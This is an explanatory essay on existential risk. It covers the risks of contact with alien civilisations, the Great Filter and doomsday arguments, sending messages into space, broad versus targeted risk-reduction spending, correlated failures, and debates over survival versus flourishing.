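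Agreeing to ignore a message from another civilisation would be harder than Sagan thought. He believed receiving one posed few dangers, since people could decode it slowly and ignore anything they disliked. But telescopes in many countries could pick up the same signal, and if it described a powerful machine, a single government or company could build it.

He also hoped that human hostilities would fade once people compared themselves with truly different beings. Baum and colleagues think detecting such beings might instead start new quarrels. They suggest it might resemble the Copernican revolution, which changed how people thought without radically altering geopolitics. The Thirty Years' War began in Europe 75 years after Copernicus published his book.

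### Would survivors be cooperative?

Baum and colleagues see reasons to expect aliens to be cooperative. Refusing to cooperate is risky, so uncooperative civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, and those that last long enough to explore the galaxy may have outgrown aggression. If this is right, an old civilisation would be safer to meet than a young one, and its survival would be some evidence that cooperation helps civilisations last.

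Small differences in risk can have a large effect over time. Suppose that half of all civilisations are cooperative and face a 1% risk of extinction per century, while the other half are uncooperative and face 2%. After 50,000 years, fewer than one in a hundred of the cooperative ones would remain, but they would outnumber the uncooperative ones by 160 to one.

Civilisations can also become safer without becoming cooperative. Suppose one in ten of the uncooperative civilisations starts out united under a conqueror, who rules so tightly that the risk falls to 0.5% per century. After 50,000 years, these empires would make up 55% of all survivors. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that selection favours whatever keeps a civilisation alive, including the permanent world tyranny that Caplan fears.

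Cooperation at home also doesn't guarantee kindness to strangers. Nineteenth-century Britain had courts, a parliament and extensive trade, and its colonists still killed most of the Aboriginal Tasmanians. Attacking an equally strong rival may be dangerous enough to shorten a civilisation's life, but attacking a much weaker one usually isn't, and humanity would almost certainly be the weaker side.

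Baum and colleagues also infer from the absence of any visible galactic empire that exponential growth probably can't continue on that scale. They conclude that the civilisations that last are likely to manage their resources well and not need Earth's. They admit two exceptions. A civilisation might expand as fast as it sustainably can and use up everything in its path, or it might have collapsed, recovered and begun to expand again.

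Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, instead expects competition to favour expansion. Colonists who spread and multiply quickly would soon outnumber those who travel slowly, stay too long in one place or choose not to multiply. Even if most civilisations stayed peacefully at home, the ones that reached us would tend to be expansionist.

Contact might also help civilisations survive. *Where is everybody?* (Bezsudnov and Snarskii, 2010) simulates this on a grid of 100 million cells. New civilisations appear at random in empty cells, grow for a fixed time and then shrink until they vanish. When two meet, both get extra time to grow, and each civilisation that later joins a group gives every member the same amount of extra time.

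The effect has a sharp threshold. In one set of runs, where civilisations had an initial growing period of seven steps, space stayed almost empty with a bonus of 28 steps, but with 38 steps the groups kept merging until they were on course to fill nearly all of it. More frequent births or a longer initial growing period lowered the threshold.

Bezsudnov and Snarskii assume that contact prolongs a civilisation's life, so their model is not evidence that it does. They suppose that civilisations die when they lose interest in the world, and that meeting others gives them new things to learn. If contact spread war or disease instead, it would shorten their lives. The results also depend on the model's assumption that dying civilisations shrink from the edges inwards. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) objects that if they died from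 the centre outwards, the frontier colonies would have much longer to meet another civilisation, and the outcome would be completely different.

### What the silence implies

Nobody has detected another civilisation. Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for lifeless matter to lead to a long-lived, visible civilisation. The improbable step might lie in our past, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, or between our present stage and the colonisation of space.

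Let $N$ be the number of stars we can observe, $p$ the chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours, and $q$ the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread visibly through space. The expected number of visible civilisations is

$$N \times p \times q$$

Suppose a star has probability $p$ of producing a civilisation like ours, and such a civilisation has probability $q$ of surviving long enough to become visible across space. The expected number of visible civilisations is then $p$ times $q$ times the number of stars, which is about $10^{22}$ in the observable universe. Since we see none, this number is probably not much greater than one. If $p$ is as low as $10^{-22}$, $q$ could be high and our prospects excellent. If $p$ is $10^{-10}$, $q$ is probably no more than about one in a trillion. We can't tell which is true from our own existence because, as with the record of close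 calls, only the successes are around to consider the question.

In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hopes that Mars is lifeless. If life had begun independently on two planets around the same star, it would probably be common, and the Great Filter, the barrier that stops life from developing into civilisations that spread through space, would be more likely to lie ahead of us. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than bacteria because they would rule out more of the early steps as the filter.

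By the same reasoning, the message Sagan hoped for would be bad news, because it would show that life reaches our stage fairly easily even though nobody has visibly colonised the galaxy. But Sagan and Hanson are partly talking about different things. A civilisation that lived quietly on its home planet for a million years would count as a survivor for Sagan but would not have passed Hanson's filter. Whether that would be a tragedy depends on how much one values the future it gave up.

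A late filter would be especially discouraging for people who rely on cooperation. Bostrom points out that the filter has to stop virtually every civilisation. Asteroids are poor candidates because some civilisations would escape them by luck. Ordinary collapses are also poor candidates because a civilisation could collapse and recover a thousand times and still have reached us long ago. If nearly every civilisation fails, the obvious remedies, including treaties and world government, have nearly always failed, come too late or never been tried. Humanity would need a reason to think its attempt was unusual. If the filter lies behind us, the silence is not evidence about whether cooperation works.

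The lack of radio signals so far is fairly weak evidence against the existence of other civilisations. *The Fermi Paradox revisited* (2022) calculates that if the galaxy contains fewer than a million civilisations, a civilisation would need to use radio for more than about 400 years before it was likely to receive a transmission from another. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) finds that several civilisations could each last between about 5,000 and 100,000 years without ever detecting one another.

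Short-lived civilisations fit well with our lack of contact, but so does intelligent life that develops late. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) examines many combinations of assumptions and identifies those under which we should expect no contact. In these combinations, life tends to need more than a billion years to emerge and become intelligent, and advanced civilisations tend to be short-lived.

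It is harder to explain why nobody has colonised the galaxy. Bostrom estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years. Only one civilisation would need to send them, so we can't explain their absence by supposing that most civilisations prefer to stay at home. Sagan thought we might simply fail to recognise the works of beings so far ahead of us, just as an isolated Amazonian society can't detect the radio traffic around it. Others suggest that aliens are hiding. According to Baum and colleagues, they might be waiting for us to reach some standard, such as international unity, before they introduce themselves. This would be hard to refute, but there is no evidence for it.

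Sagan thought that if a thorough search found no signals, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can build powerful transmitters. He concluded this because he thought life begins easily. If life rarely begins, that could explain the lack of signals without mass self-destruction.

### Estimates from being early

Some researchers try to estimate humanity's chances of survival from the fact that we live early in its possible history, an approach philosophers call the doomsday argument. Suppose a civilisation that spreads through space eventually has $R$ times as many people as one that dies young. If humanity is the only civilisation and I could equally well have been any human who ever lives, I am $R$ times as likely to be among the early humans if humanity dies young than if it spreads through space. If I start with even odds and $R$ is a million,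 the chance of a long future drops to about one in a million.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, reach a milder result by assuming that there are many civilisations. If a fraction $f$ of them are long-lived, the chance that a randomly chosen person lives in the early period of a civilisation is

$$\frac{1}{1 + f(R-1)}$$

This is much larger when $f$ is small, so finding ourselves in the early period is evidence that few civilisations last. If all values of $f$ were equally likely beforehand, our chance of a long future becomes

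$$\frac{1}{\ln R} - \frac{1}{R-1}$$

For $R$ equal to a million, this is about 7%. If civilisations must instead survive two independent threats, each with an unknown survival rate, the chance falls from 25% to about 1%. With three threats, it falls from 12.5% to about 0.2%.

Gerig and colleagues assume that we should reason as if we were chosen at random from all the people who actually exist. Under the "self-indication assumption", we reason as if we were chosen from all the people who might exist, which makes a universe more probable the more people it contains. A universe with more long-lived civilisations contains more people, and the resulting increase in its probability exactly cancels the effect, so the chance stays at 50%. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about which assumption is right.

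The self-indication assumption can produce its own pessimism. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, combine it with the idea that some civilisations expand across many galaxies. The assumption now favours universes with many young civilisations like ours. If a large share of these went on to expand, they would have filled the space in which later ones could appear. Universes in which few expand therefore have more room for people in our position. If $P(q)$ is the probability that somebody first gave to a fraction $q$ of civilisations expanding, it becomes proportional to

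$$\frac{P(q)}{q}$$

If all values of $q$ from 1% to 100% were equally likely at first, the average falls from about 50% to 21%. If the range starts at 0.01%, the average falls to 11%.

| We reason as if we were | Other assumptions | Chance of a long future, starting from about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Any human who ever lives | Humanity is alone | One in a million |
| Anyone who actually exists | There are many civilisations | 7% |
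| Anyone who might exist | Expanding civilisations don't crowd out new ones | 50% |
| Anyone who might exist | Expanding civilisations fill the space, and at least 1% of civilisations expand | 21% |

The first three rows use $R$ equal to a million. The last row gives the chance of expanding into space, which a surviving civilisation might not want to do. However, Olson and Ord show that the same adjustment applies separately to every independent hurdle that all civilisations face, so it also makes survival look less likely.

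If the frequency of young civilisations is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, a search of the sky wouldn't improve this estimate, whatever astronomers found. They could learn how often expanding civilisations appear, but not whether young civilisations are rare or whether few of them expand. Only our own successful expansion would cancel the adjustment, and by then we would no longer need the estimate.

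Olson and Ord offer an indirect test. Slow expansion also leaves more room for young civilisations, so their reasoning predicts that spacecraft can't go very fast. Somebody who initially thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should become 99.9% sure of the lower one. If engineers found that much faster ships were practical, that would cast doubt on both the speed prediction and the pessimism about survival.

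These arguments give little basis for policy. They all start from the fact that we live early, but their conclusions range from near-certain doom to no change at all. None uses information about pandemics, weapons or treaties. Gerig and colleagues recommend spending heavily on preventing known threats and on colonising space, but the case for doing so hardly depends on their calculation.

### Whether to send messages

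In *The Search for Signals from Space*, Sagan notes that listening for messages wouldn't reveal us to hostile aliens. Transmitting is more controversial. The Nobel Prize-winning astronomer Martin Ryle opposed it because he feared an attack. The geographer Jared Diamond, who has studied what happened when human societies met, called astronomers who were preparing to send signals "naïve, even dangerous".

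Supporters of sending can reply that it is too late to hide. Baum and colleagues note that radio and television broadcasts have leaked into space for about a century, so an advanced civilisation within 100 light-years might already know about us. It might also notice changes in Earth's atmosphere. But ordinary broadcasts weaken quickly with distance. A powerful beam aimed at a particular star would be far easier to detect, so a deliberate message could still do harm.

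Baum and colleagues advise senders to write any messages cautiously and begin with simple mathematics. In 1974 the Arecibo telescope sent a picture that included the structure of DNA and the outline of a human body. Baum and colleagues worry that such details could help a hostile civilisation design a biological weapon. The Arecibo message is unlikely to cause trouble, since it is heading for a star cluster 24,000 light-years away, but senders could choose much nearer targets. Baum and colleagues also want a formal risk analysis before the next attempt, though they admit that it would be difficult to estimate the risks from beings nobody has observed.

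Sending messages to other civilisations is a poor way to reduce today's risks because replies would take too long. If the nearest civilisation is 300 light-years away, we would wait at least 600 years for an answer. At Ord's estimated risk of one in six per century, humanity would have only a one in three chance of getting through those 600 years without an existential catastrophe. A message already on its way to us could arrive next year, so listening offers people alive now most of the benefit at much less risk.

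Any group with a large enough transmitter can send a message on everyone's behalf, and nobody can call it back, so the unilateralist's curse applies on a global scale. Requiring broad international agreement before anyone transmits would do very little harm, since a ten-year delay hardly matters when a reply takes centuries.

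## Weighing cooperation against other ways to reduce risk

Listening for messages from space is cheap, but most ways of reducing existential risk compete for the same money and the same few specialists. A foundation with $100 million could pay for unofficial talks between Chinese and American officials, or for vaccines against viruses that might cause a pandemic. The talks are a broad measure that might reduce many risks by improving relations between the two countries, while the vaccines are a targeted measure against pandemics.

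Beckstead (2013), in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, asked whether it is better to prepare for particular challenges or to improve humanity's ability to deal with whatever comes. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* explains that broad measures usually need more steps to produce a result but can produce it in more ways.

Suppose each step has a 70% chance of working. A targeted measure with a single path of two steps succeeds 49% of the time. A path of five steps succeeds only 17% of the time, but a broad measure with ten independent paths of that length has an 84% chance of at least one working. If all ten start with the same step, such as keeping the two governments talking, the chance falls to 66%.

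People who favour broad work often appeal to history. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who wants to save humanity from destruction and spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse. He would have done more good by contributing to science or trade. Toby Ord replies that the comparison is misleading because most of today's risk comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, so someone who works on engineered viruses is studying a real danger.

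### The usual criteria

Effective altruists commonly compare problems by three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort goes into it already. With suitable units, they multiply to give the value of an extra dollar:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

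For existential risk, it also makes sense to ask how many dangers a measure addresses and whether it would still help if the usual view of those dangers is wrong. Suppose a targeted programme cuts total risk by 10% if it is aimed at the main danger and by nothing otherwise, while a broad one cuts it by 3% whatever the main danger is. The targeted programme is better on average if its backers are more than 30% sure of their target.

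Ord argues for targeted work mainly because it is neglected. According to Wikipedia's article on *The Precipice*, he estimated in 2020 that the world spent less than 0.001% of its output on it. That is roughly $1 billion a year at most. He thinks broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much, which would be $10 trillion or more, so his comparison must count much of what governments spend on areas such as schools and research. The comparison is a good reason not to give the next million dollars to education in general, but it has little bearing on small parts of broad work, such as crisis communication between nuclear powers.

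### Vaccines or diplomacy

Pandemic defences are a useful comparison for better relations between great powers. Brian Tomasik's essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013) reproduces the median estimates from a 2008 survey of researchers, which put the chance of human extinction this century at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 4% from war. The survey is old and informal, and the two figures overlap because a war could release an engineered disease.

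| Criterion | Pandemic defences | Better relations between great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2% chance of extinction | 4% chance of extinction |
| Tractability | Known methods, such as vaccine factories and disease monitoring | Very difficult overall, easier for single tasks |
| Neglectedness | Too little money for the worst cases, despite large health budgets | Many diplomats, but few people who also understand new technologies |
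| Breadth | Natural and engineered disease | War, arms races and other risks that need joint action |
| If the usual picture is wrong | Little use against other dangers | Some use against unforeseen dangers, but a bad agreement could add to them |

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, puts the cost of preventing the next pandemic at $297 billion. If that spending halved the 2% extinction risk, each percentage point of reduction would cost $297 billion. To match that rate, a $1 billion diplomatic programme would have to remove only about one part in 1,200 of the risk from war. Nobody could measure such a small change, so the programme's backers would never find out whether they had succeeded. The first few billion spent on pandemic defences would also probably do far more good than the average billion.

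The weak point of diplomacy is that it is hard to make progress on. In *Great power conflict*, Clare (2023) puts the chance of a great-power conflict this century at 45% but is unsure which new efforts would help. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the profile, considers the risk very difficult to reduce and recommends specialising in both geopolitics and a technology such as AI. Founders Pledge also thinks progress is more likely on specific issues. In Thomson's *Getting traction on great power risks*, a former diplomat complains that effective altruists have modelled great-power war but paid almost no attention to whether anyone can do much about it.

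The claim that cooperation helps against many risks also needs checking for each risk. *International cooperation as a tool to reduce two x-risks* calls cooperation an especially good bet because the least careful country largely determines the danger from both AI and engineered pandemics. That reasoning is plausible when safety depends on countries showing restraint, but not when it depends on discoveries such as vaccines.

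The published comparisons mostly rely on judgement. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* claims that the fight against infectious disease has saved more lives since 1960 than world peace would have. This strongly supports targeted work, but the death toll from war leaves out the nuclear war that could have happened, which matters most for extinction. International aid also helped to eradicate smallpox, so cooperation deserves some of the credit for disease control's best-known success.

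Many programmes combine the two approaches. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) separates general promotion of peace from work on specific weapons and technologies. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) recommended international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, rules for research on cooling the planet, and more international attention to existential risk. It judged its proposals by their likely impact and how easy progress would be. A pandemic exercise gives officials from rival countries practice in working together on a particular problem, so it is easier to see whether they have learned anything.

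### When connection spreads failure

Cooperation can also turn a local disaster into a general one. Suppose two settlements have no contact and each faces a 10% chance of destruction. The chance that both perish is 1%. If they integrate, the risk to each falls to 5%, but they become so dependent on each other that they survive or perish together. The chance that both perish therefore rises to 5%.

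Most inhabitants would sensibly vote to integrate, since each person's own risk falls from 10% to 5%. The expected number of settlements destroyed also halves, from 0.2 to 0.1. But the chance that nobody survives is five times as high, so a policy that saves lives on average can make extinction more likely.

Real connections lie between these extremes. If each settlement has a risk $q$ after they connect, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both perish is

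$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

With $q$ at 5%, the chance that both settlements fail stays below the original 1% only if the correlation between their failures is less than about 0.16. If they always fail together, integration would have to cut each settlement's risk tenfold, from 10% to 1%, to match isolation.

Engineers often use modular designs, in which parts support each other but can separate when one fails. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, their lines to France disconnected automatically, and most of Europe kept its supply. France and Morocco then sent power that helped restart the grid. During COVID-19, New Zealand similarly closed its border to most travellers but continued to receive goods, scientific data and eventually vaccines.

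Suppose the two settlements exchange knowledge but keep separate food, power and software. Each has an independent 6% risk of perishing, and there is a 0.2% chance of a disaster that destroys both. The chance that both perish is then about 0.56%, which is lower than under either isolation or full integration. The advantage over isolation disappears if the chance of a shared disaster exceeds about 0.64%.

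A protective system can become a shared point of failure. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, give the example of spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. If a war or solar storm stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had prevented would arrive quickly, on top of the first disaster. Countries could share the research without depending on the spraying.

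Groups that share only knowledge can still fail for the same reason. Two settlements that rely on the same faulty vaccine can both be harmed, however carefully they guard their borders. Modularity therefore also requires some variety in how people use shared knowledge, which partial contact between groups can help to preserve.

### Survival and the quality of the future

Some philosophers think preventing extinction should not be the main goal. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), William MacAskill writes the value of the future as $S \times F$, where $S$ is the chance of survival and $F$ is the value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the best it could feasibly achieve. By "survival" he means avoiding any near-term event that locks in a future of almost no value, including an AI takeover that leaves people alive.

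In his example, survival has an 80% chance and the future is worth 10% of its potential. The expected value is 0.08. Perfect safety would raise it by 0.02, while a perfect future for those who survive would raise it by 0.72. Poor futures are therefore a problem 36 times as large as non-survival:

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{(1-S)F} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.1} = 36$$

The ratio is above one whenever $S$ is larger than $F$, but its size depends heavily on both guesses:

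| Chance of survival | If the future is worth 10% of its potential | If 50% | If 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 80% | 36 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 99% | 891 | 99 | 11 |

Hardly anybody can check the guess for $F$. MacAskill thinks a future that looked like utopia to us could still miss most of the good that is possible, just as a rich modern country would amaze a medieval peasant but is far from perfect. Somebody satisfied with a peaceful, comfortable Earth might put $F$ near 90% and reach the opposite conclusion.

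The figure of 36 also measures the size of the whole problem, which is a poor guide to what the next project would achieve. In the same example, raising $F$ by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising $S$ by one point. But a 10% improvement in either, taking $S$ from 80% to 88% or $F$ from 10% to 11%, adds the same value. MacAskill admits that it is much less clear how to improve the future than how to protect it, and that his argument may fail here.

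He expects work on survival to attract more support because people don't want to die, whereas few care whether society makes a subtle moral mistake thousands of years from now. He may be right, but governments have also neglected survival, even where protection would be worth the money to living voters.

Commenters on his post disagree about which aim is safer. One argues that survival could be bad if it meant vast numbers of animals or digital minds suffering. Another replies that attempts to create a good future can easily backfire, and that preventing extinction is often the more reliable choice. For example, legal rights might protect digital minds from abuse, but if the minds soon outnumbered people and could vote, humans would lose control of their societies.

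MacAskill aims for "viatopia", a state of society with very little existential risk, room for many moral views, and thoughtful ways of making large decisions. Cooperation could raise both $S$ and $F$ in his formula. If better institutions raised $S$ from 80% to 82% and $F$ from 10% to 11%, the value of the future would rise from 0.08 to about 0.09, mostly because of the change in $F$.

The way people achieve cooperation therefore matters. A world government that raised the chance of survival from 80% to 95% would still do net harm if it reduced the value of a surviving future from 10% of its potential to below about 8.4%, which a stable tyranny could easily do.

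### Compromise after a catastrophe

Most catastrophes would leave many survivors, and Tomasik asks how they would treat each other. He expects famine, disease and economic collapse to make wars more likely. War gives governments reasons to develop technology faster and take greater risks with it, as they did in the Manhattan Project and most later nuclear programmes. If governments then raced to build powerful AI, the winner might impose its values instead of seeking a compromise.

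Compromise can leave both sides better off because they often want different things. Suppose two equally strong factions could fight for control of a future worth 100 to whichever controls it, and the fight would destroy a fifth of that value. Each faction's expected value from fighting is 40. If one cares mainly about protecting wilderness and the other about building cities, they might divide the land so that each gets 70. This works only if each trusts the other to keep to the division later, and that trust is harder to establish after a war.

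A common danger might also bring enemies together. In the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, researchers reduced hostility between two groups of boys at a summer camp by giving them problems that neither group could solve alone. Governments founded the United Nations after the Second World War. But Tomasik thinks that wars usually lead to more wars, and he would rather build cooperation directly than hope that a disaster will produce it. He argues that direct work involves fewer steps, and in 2013 he thought cooperation over advanced AI received less money than preventing catastrophes.

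Tomasik favours cooperation in the essay even though he doesn't consider human survival good in itself. He prioritises reducing suffering, and in 2015 he withdrew his support for preventing extinction from causes other than AI because he fears that future civilisations will spread suffering through space. He still opposes causing catastrophes. Cooperation therefore appeals to people who disagree about whether a long future is desirable, which makes it more robust to moral error than most other measures.

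Not everything with a cooperative purpose serves both aims. Tomasik's argument supports avoiding disasters and keeping societies stable, but it gives little support to shelters and other ways to recover, because these would help humanity survive after a conflict but would do nothing to prevent it. Someone whose main concern is extinction would reasonably value shelters more.

### Who defines the risks

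All these comparisons depend on what people count as an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. This approach combines the wish to maximise total wellbeing, the hope that humans will become something better, and the belief that the distant future matters overwhelmingly.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Under that definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think most people would find this odd. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes this outlook.

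Cremer and Kemp also worry that the field depends on a few rich donors and elite universities. By December 2021, they had counted $196 million in grants for AI risks and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness from a single foundation, Open Philanthropy. Money from one source can affect which questions researchers ask and which criticisms they publish, though it doesn't make the research wrong.

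Cremer and Kemp's criticism of methods is more useful for comparing strategies. Researchers often list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone, but a disaster also depends on who is exposed, how vulnerable they are and how others respond. A volcanic eruption too small to threaten humanity directly might still disable vital infrastructure. Cremer and Kemp recommend looking for causes that several risks share, which supports doing at least some broad work.

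They also object to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving $10^{20}$ future lives has an expected value of 100 billion lives, so it would rank above saving a billion living people for certain. Few people would accept this, especially if both numbers were guesses.

Preventing a disaster can create dangers too. Cremer and Kemp call these response risks and warn that governments often use emergencies to take powers they later keep. They cite a study in which countries whose leaders had more emergency powers suffered more deaths in natural disasters, even after accounting for the severity of the disasters. Any global body with the power to stop an extinction threat would need limits on when it could declare such a threat.

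They want researchers to separate the study of extinction from the question of which futures are good, state their assumptions, and let a wider range of people decide which risks to accept. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, propose the same for catastrophic climate risks, with public deliberation informed by scientific assessments.

Defenders of the field have a good reply to the criticism of its values, which is that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on the techno-utopian approach. Someone could reject posthuman futures, want eight billion ordinary people to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and give each future life only 1% of the weight of a present one. With lives of 80 years, those future people together would still count for about 12 times as much as everyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley make their case by counting only the benefits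 to living Americans.

Public deliberation is also limited, because a citizens' panel can decide whether a safer laboratory is worth higher taxes but can't work out how likely the laboratory is to leak. Cremer and Kemp's complaint that researchers dismiss bans and pauses has become less accurate, because AI executives and scientists publicly discussed slowing development in 2026. People still disagree about who should set limits on AI development, and companies that would profit from those limits shouldn't decide alone.

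### Can civilisation act as one agent?

People who compare these strategies often treat humanity as a single agent with one budget and one plan. In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) suggests that a civilisation could be an agent, with virtues such as patience or prudence, because groups can do things that no member can do alone. For example, a crew can navigate a large warship by combining their measurements, although no single sailor could.

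Sandberg argues that a civilisation can make real choices, contrary to some theories of history in which individual actions average out like collisions between gas molecules. His reason is that small groups sometimes change the whole system, as the delegates who designed the postwar monetary order at Bretton Woods did in 1944. He also argues that institutions preserve decisions and make behaviour more regular, so such changes need not make history too chaotic for a civilisation to have a character.

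Sandberg concludes that humanity has only a little of this autonomy today. It can sometimes act together, as it did through the Montreal Protocol, but individual states can still block or ignore common decisions. He doesn't think greater autonomy requires a singleton, since a person can act deliberately despite conflicting impulses. He also thinks global cooperation may be part of being properly peaceful. A world in which tyranny or mutual nuclear threats prevented war would be peaceful for the wrong reasons.

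Treating civilisation as an agent helps to identify what it lacks, such as a way to learn from mistakes or keep long-term promises, but is much less helpful for deciding who should pay. A patient civilisation might leave easily mined coal in the ground for the survivors of a future collapse. A patient person gives up something now for their own later benefit, but here a mining town would lose its income for strangers who might never need the coal, and somebody would have to compensate the miners.
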